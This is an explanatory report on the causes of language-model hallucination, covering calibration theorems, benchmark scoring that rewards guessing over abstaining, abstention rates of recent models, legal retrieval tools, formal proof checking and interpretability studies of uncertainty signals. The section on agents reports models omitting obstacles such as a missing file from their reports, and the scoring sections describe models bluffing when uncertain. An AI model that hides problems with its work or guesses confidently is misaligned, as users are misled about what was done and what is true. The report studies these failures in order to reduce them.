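- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

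Half the items in the "is it valid?" test are valid texts from the training distribution. The other half are false texts from E, all equally likely. A classifier has to label each item valid or false, and any language model can serve as one. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "false". Theorem 1 then states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

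Producing true statements is therefore at least roughly as hard as recognizing them.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When it labels a false text valid, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. When it labels a true text false, the model gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model generates such low-probability texts, as a group, about as often as they occur in the training distribution. The true texts in the group can account for at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so most of the group's probability must go to false texts.

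A single birthday shows how the numbers work. Suppose the model has no information about the date, and leave "I don't know" aside for now. One date is right, so |V| = 1, and 364 are wrong, so |E| = 364. The model guesses evenly and gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels all 365 dates false. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the true one. Since the true date makes up half the test, err_iiv = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so both totals in the definition of δ are zero, and δ = 0. The bound is

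err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 1 − 1/364

or about 99.73%. The true error rate of an even guess is 364/365, which is higher by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know", although the training distribution always gives the date. This makes the error rate zero but leaves the model uncalibrated. The classifier still mislabels the true date, so err_iiv is still 1/2, but δ is now 1 because the model gives all its probability to a reply that the training distribution never contains. The bound therefore drops below zero and rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues work through much the same case in the lecture notes.

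### Why pretraining favors the guess

Pretraining, by contrast, favors guessing over "I don't know." It minimizes the loss, which for each training text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model sees a sentence giving someone's birthday for the first time. If it had spread its probability evenly over the 365 dates, its loss on the date is about 5.9. If it had put 99% on "I don't know" and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is about 10.5. Training reduces this higher loss by making "I don't know" less likely and the date in the text more likely.

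Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. If the texts above the threshold have too little or too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down by the same factor would lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this change equals δ in size, so δ is zero wherever the loss has reached a minimum. A model that can make this simple adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. A small δ is a weaker property than full calibration because it concerns only a single threshold.

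Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of the data did, and they abstained when they themselves lacked the fact. Someone who writes an obituary, for example, knows the date of birth, so the text contains little information about which facts the model will lack.

### Facts that appear only once

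For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues use the training data to estimate the misclassification rate, which Theorem 1 does not specify. By their estimate, the rate of false answers is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. National capitals appear many times, so the lower bound for them is close to zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

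The proof relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts never appeared. A model has to guess at those missing facts, even if it remembers everything it saw only once.

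The full statement includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The corrections matter unless the data set is very large. With s = 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples about birthdays and about 19% for a billion.

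The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also shows that the bound is close to the best possible, by constructing a calibrated model that nearly meets it. The model memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that appear only once. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It still gives false answers at a rate of about s.

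This result only partly explains the *Varghese* citation. It covers questions that each have one correct answer, and the lawyer's question may have had none except "I found no such case". The theory also doesn't easily explain invented references in general, which have been one of the most prominent kinds of false output. Kalai and colleagues point out that references tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so few should be facts that appear only once in the training data. They suggest that the cause here could be a poor model, in the sense that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

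"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the trigram as its simplest example of a poor model. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. A trigram model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but in both cases it uses only the words "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much training data it has. Modern models use far more context, but they still store information imperfectly, and a citation that appeared fifty times in the training data can come out with the wrong page number.

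### What the proofs assume

The assumption of error-free data is unrealistic, but it probably makes the result conservative. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say they expect real data, with its errors and half-truths, to lead to even more false output, though they do not prove this.

The once-seen result requires stronger assumptions. Questions in use must follow the same distribution as those in training, and each fact must have a single correct wording. The correct answers must also be random and independent of one another. Birthdays come close to this, but citations don't, because a volume number indicates the year, and a model that learns such patterns can beat a random guess on some parts. Kalai and colleagues call the setting "stylized". They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely supported the predicted relationship among false answers, once-seen facts and calibration.

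The assumption about calibration matters most because it holds much better for pretrained models than for the assistants people use. The preprint includes OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred replies.

### Whether false answers are inevitable

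Some researchers make the stronger claim that no training method could free a language model from false answers. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued for this in *Hallucination is Inevitable* by adapting Georg Cantor's 19th-century proof that some infinities are larger than others.

In one proof, set in a formal world, every question has exactly one correct output. All the models in some class, at every stage of their training, are listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The correct output for s₀ is defined as something other than what h₀ gives, the correct output for s₁ as something other than what h₁ gives, and so on down both lists. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

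The mathematics is sound, but the construction defines what is true based on what the models output, and birthdays and court decisions don't depend on that output. The theorem shows that any model would fail on some possible set of truths, not that it would fail on the truths people ask about. Xu and colleagues reply that the result carries over because the formal world is part of the real one, which is the weakest step in their argument. They do name some concrete tasks that are beyond any model with limited computing time, such as listing every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet, where the list doubles each time n increases by one, but finding the first page of a case is not that kind of task.

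They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge, for example from a search engine.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept a version of the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a false answer, if people hardly ever ask those questions. Suppose people pick whole numbers so that 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but together they come up about once in a million picks. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough error-free data, some training method can make the probability of a false output as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is.

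Suzuki and colleagues base their proof on a lookup program called Rote Memorizer. It stores the questions and answers in its training data and returns an empty string when a question matches none of them. It succeeds because the training data eventually contain nearly every question that anyone will ask, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The researchers do not recommend the program for actual use. Their result shows that the diagonal argument does not explain false citations, but it offers no practical way to prevent them.

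Kalai and colleagues answer the inevitability claim more directly in the preprint. Someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", which have only been through pretraining. The example refutes the claim in its most general form, though few people would use such a system in place of a chatbot. It holds even though three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being fixable.

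A system that is never wrong may have to leave some questions unanswered even though they have answers. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows this for formal theories that include ordinary arithmetic. In such a theory, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. A program could answer "yes" to mean that a statement is provable, answer "no" to mean that it is refutable, or abstain. Imamura uses a classical result in logic to show that if the program always finishes and is never wrong, it must abstain on some statements that the theory settles, as well as on those it doesn't.

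Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often deployed models are wrong. It also has exceptions. A program can in principle decide every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Case citations are simpler still, because the printed decisions of the federal courts of appeals form a finite list. No theorem about computability prevents a system from checking that list for *Varghese* and reporting that the case isn't there.

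### How much next-token prediction explains

A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it produces a likely continuation where a database would return "not found." Its false citations look right because the same process that learns the format of a citation also fills in the arbitrary details. A pretrained model should make fewer errors in spelling, which follows patterns it can learn, than in the birthdays of obscure people, which do not.

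The pressure to guess comes from matching the distribution of the training text with limited data. The popular explanation, that a chatbot "only predicts the next word", puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that their analysis does not depend on predicting one word at a time, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A system that produced a whole citation in a single step would face the same bound if its developers had fitted it to the same text in the same way. Generating word by word may add errors, for example when an early token commits the reply to giving a date, but Theorem 1 does not depend on them.

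Next-token prediction also does not settle what a finished assistant will do. Post-training changes the probabilities, and it can move them from the 365 dates to "I don't know". Such a model would be miscalibrated in the sense of δ, and Theorem 1 would then allow it an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues draw this conclusion, writing that post-trained models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". But a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident, which makes its false answers worse. GPT-4's lower calibration after reinforcement learning therefore does not show whether its problem with false answers improved or worsened.

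A small test in the preprint shows that two models can answer the same question differently even though both generate text by predicting one token at a time. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Language models receive text as tokens, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

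Other tests show that models still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. None of them searched the web, and each gave a different wrong answer. These few questions were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how common such answers are. But all three products had been through post-training meant to reduce false answers, and each could have answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which give no credit for abstaining.

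## How scoring rewards guessing, and how often current models decline to answer

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The most common rule gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a false answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

### When errors cost nothing

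If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering. Answering therefore raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about a person's birthday and answers "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, it would score about ten points more than a model that always abstains. It would also make about 3,640 false statements without losing any points.

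In the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test marks each reply right or wrong and gives abstentions no credit, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. The list of plausible answers is finite and at least one of them is correct, so at least one must have a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

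The result doesn't apply where the marking scheme counts "I don't know" as the correct answer. BBQ, a test for social bias, has many such questions. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench has language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even this scale may reward bluffing, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a programming test, gives a model zero whether it submits a broken fix or admits that it couldn't find one.

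Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and which versions to release. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training the same model under two scoring rules. Developers can also resist the pressure to raise these scores, since OpenAI released a model that looks worse on accuracy than its predecessor.

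That model is GPT-5-mini, and the older one is o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models each question alone, then repeated the test with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
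| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini scored nearly five points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although more than three quarters of its replies were false. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

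### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious repair is to take off L points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

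If a model is 60% sure of an answer and a wrong answer loses L = 3 points, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy, answering earns 0.6 on average and abstaining still earns 0, so guessing scores better.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving L/(1 + L) points for an abstention and none for an error. With L = 3, an abstention earns 0.75 points, more than the 0.6 that the uncertain answer earns on average.

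Human exams have penalized wrong answers for decades, but the penalties are often small. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That made a blind guess worth zero on average. Any chance of being right above 20% made guessing worthwhile, so a student who could rule out a single option still gained by guessing.

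The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer could do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They cite a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and performance report published with the model. The net score subtracts one point per error, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. A lawyer about to file a brief would want a much higher threshold. In a talk on the work, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala proposed making the penalty as large as the situation requires.

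A model also can't adjust its answers to a penalty that appears only in the marking scheme and not in the question. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose the "open rubric", which means writing the scoring rule into the question.

### The open-rubric experiment

They tried the idea on the same 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check as a remedy for false answers. In this check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. Like Farquhar and colleagues' method, the check relies on invented details changing from one run to the next.

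The results below are those without any stated rule. Each model's share of wrong answers is calculated as its accuracy minus its average score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

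The check removed about two thirds of the false answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Accuracy fell because the two answers sometimes disagreed when the first was right.

Kalai and colleagues then added the rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Now the check raised every model's average score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At a penalty of 0, the gains were only a point or two, and they came from a different procedure. Abstaining would have been pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

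Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Gemini 3 Pro started much higher and gained only 0.03.

The models remained overconfident even after reading the penalty for an error. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model chose to give were right, although answering was worthwhile only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

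Kalai and colleagues used default settings, so their experiment doesn't fairly rank the four companies. It shows that stating penalties in the prompt would help a useful remedy score well on a leaderboard. The more important limitation is that nobody trained a model to do well on such a leaderboard and then observed how it behaved with ordinary users. They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

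### How often late-2026 models decline

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of factual knowledge, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. An abstention counts as zero, which is the same as L = 1. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

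A year later, in early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. They were tested on a harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026. It drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. According to its methodology, models answer the 3,000 questions without search or other tools. Eighty-six models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, so leaked answers probably don't explain the improvement.

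Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did *not* answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its score of 54, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered or incomplete. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, the highest accuracy of any model, but its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore near 70%, although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

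Which of these two models is better depends on the penalty. Fable 5.1 is more accurate, but Carbon scores higher with L = 1. With L = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. With L = 9, Carbon would still be above zero and Fable 5.1 far below it. Neither model was told about these larger penalties, so this only rescores the answers they gave, but users rarely state their penalties either.

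New versions don't always abstain more. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5.1's accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that the new model gave just under two more correct answers and just under two more wrong ones per hundred questions, which is why its overall score did not change. A user who minded a wrong answer more than they valued a correct one would have been better off with Fable 5.

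Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern. When it came out in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but more inclined to answer when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. For OpenAI's models, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, so developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

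The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in early November, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score or accuracy. Neither was Command A+, which had the third-lowest rate, 14%. A model doesn't need the most knowledge to decline at the right moment. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

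One prominent leaderboard has changed its scoring to discourage unlikely guesses. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an overall index in which AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and the share of non-hallucinations (one minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, answers half of the others wrongly and declines the rest. If it answers one more question, with probability p of being right, its index rises by an expected 0.10 × p through accuracy and falls by 0.05 × (2 − p) through the hallucination rate, both divided by the number of questions. A guess therefore lowers its expected score if p is below 2/3. However, most of the index consists of other tests, and HLE-Diamond, for example, gives credit only for correct answers.

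All these rates come from hard factual questions, so they don't measure how often models make false statements in everyday use. They are also weak evidence of how models handle questions that have no answer, such as a request for a precedent that no court ever set. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., Meta, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. It found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Those models are now old, and the later gains on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to unanswerable questions.

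### When an agent leaves out the problem

Many people now use models as agents, which carry out tasks using files and software and then report back. An agent can mislead by omission, without stating anything false. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

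If a model doesn't mention that a file is missing, a question-and-answer benchmark would not count the omission as an error. But in office work, reporting a missing file is the closest equivalent to saying "insufficient data", and a user who isn't told will assume that the work is complete.

Scoring may also encourage agents to hand in work they aren't sure of. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, an agent reads case documents and writes memos, summaries and contract changes. It can abandon a task and give a reason, but this earns zero, as does any task in which it makes a serious false statement. This removes the reward for confabulating, but, as with plain accuracy scoring, an honest withdrawal earns no more than a failed attempt. An agent that isn't sure therefore still gains on average by handing something in. Artificial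 Analysis separately publishes the average number of false statements per task, excluding abandoned tasks.

### Giving the model documents to work from

If a search first retrieves a court opinion and places it in the model's input, the model will probably copy the correct page number from it. But the model can still misread the opinion or cite it for a claim it doesn't support.

*Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, measured how often legal research tools still hallucinate when they use retrieval. The journal version appeared in 2025. The researchers wrote just over 200 questions and registered their plan before testing Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without retrieval. Some questions were ordinary legal research, some depended on a particular place or date, some asked for simple facts, and some contained a false premise. A reply counted as a hallucination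 if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The second criterion matters because a real case cited for something it never decided can mislead a court as badly as an invented one.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers or no answer to more than 60%, so its full answers were wrong almost as often as they were right. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%.

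One of the false premises was that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, when she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information about the case. A search for *Obergefell* would have found a real opinion, so the failure came after the search.

These rates are shares of all questions, whereas Artificial Analysis uses only the questions a model did not answer accurately, so the two are hard to compare. Lexis+ AI did not answer 35 of every 100 questions accurately, and it gave false or unsupported answers to 17 of those 35. Its 17% rate would therefore be about 49% by Artificial Analysis's formula. The products have also changed since Magesh and colleagues tested them in 2024.

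Harvey LAB-AA tests newer models, but it measures how faithfully they work from supplied documents. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law, and the agent has only those documents and no internet access. One language model flags possible false statements in the finished work, and another checks each flag against the documents and discards the mistaken ones. The test counts contradictions of the documents, content wrongly attributed to them, and specific claims about the matter with no basis in the record. It excludes citations to case law and statutes, so a memo full of invented precedents could pass the hallucination check. A good result would show that a model stays close to its documents, which retrieval is supposed to make easier, but not that lawyers can trust its legal citations.

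A lookup system can also check citations after the model writes them, as the tool LawSites tried does. This catches an invented case like *Varghese*, but it can't tell whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it. Retrieval and lookup also can't supply facts nobody has recorded. Kalai and colleagues note that a search engine doesn't help with an unlisted birthday, and that accuracy scores still favor a guess.

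### Formal checking

Mathematics has a stricter source of truth. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language that a program can check, and the program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A model can then guess freely, because a wrong guess uses some computing time but never reaches the reader as a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

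The checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to make sure that this statement is the conjecture they meant. For a famous conjecture, that is much less work than checking the proof. A program can't fully check a legal brief. It can confirm that a cited case exists and begins on a given page, but someone has to read and interpret the case to decide whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

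## Whether models detect that they do not know

External tools such as databases and proof checkers can catch a language model's errors. In *The Last Question*, Multivac could tell without outside help that its data were insufficient. A language model with a similar ability could decline to answer instead of inventing something.

Researchers look for a signal that a model doesn't know an answer by studying models whose internal numbers they can read. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list in a few dozen successive layers. The hidden state may differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. Finding this difference proves little by itself, because it can exist without affecting the reply. The better experiments also alter the hidden state and check whether the reply changes.

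AUROC, the usual measure of how well a signal separates two groups, is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary.

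For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. They ranked the features by their worst result across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for athletes would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men", and another on "20 Angry Men" and Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

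These features also affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names while adding a large amount of one feature to its hidden state. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every time, and it also refused when asked about a famous player. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

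The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining creates the signal and post-training connects it to "I don't know". *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) is consistent with this account. It covers small models without assistant training, which predicted text on unfamiliar topics less well but did not express more uncertainty about it. One of them, trained on classical Chinese, expressed less uncertainty on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. Its training texts contain many courtly phrases such as "This foolish minister does not know", which it reproduced mostly on familiar topics.

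### Claude's "can't answer" pathway

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) traces a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, the researchers' method estimates which features strengthen or weaken which others.

Researchers invented a person named Michael Batkin. When Claude simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

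When Claude acts as an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" activates features that strengthen this group and none that suppress it. "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to Jordan, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "basketball". Anthropic calls it counterintuitive that Claude declines by default, though a lookup system does the same.

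When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing those features during the question about Jordan sometimes led it to reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

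The pathway can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which can respond to a name even when the model has no answer, and this kept Claude from declining. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question too.

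### Measuring how much the answers vary

A different approach ignores the internals and asks the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues at OATML did this in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. Their system samples several answers, usually ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The simplest version then computes

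H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model where a minor novelist died, and five sampled answers are "Lyon", "It was Lyon", "She died in Lyon", "Geneva" and "Turin". The first three mean the same thing and form one group, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H is about 0.95. A method that compared only the wording would give ln 5, or about 1.61, because no two of these answers are identical. If all five had meant Lyon, H would be 0, and if they had named five different cities, it would be 1.61. A system could decline to answer whenever H is above some threshold, such as 0.5.

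Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. The models tested, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old. The method can also group answers wrongly. It once treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service launched, and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

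A larger gap is repeated errors, because five identical false answers have an entropy of zero. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024).

### Familiarity is not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the strongest reason to doubt that models have a general signal for error. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete more than 12,000 factual sentences. For each false completion, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A large change meant the error depended on something the model had learned about that subject.

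One kind of error comes from associations in the training text. Obama and Chicago often appear together there, so a model completes the false sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" much as it would complete a true one. The researchers' example of a true one is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so the association evidently misleads people too. The other kind of error is a guess about somebody obscure, which depends little on the person's name.

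Detectors did well on the guesses, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama. On errors like Obama's birthplace they scored between 0.48 and 0.69, in some cases no better than chance. Llama refused 82% of new guesses after being trained to refuse guesses, but only 33% of new errors like the birthplace one after being trained to refuse those. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Errors like the birthplace one made up only about a sixth of Llama's false answers, but they were concentrated among popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often.

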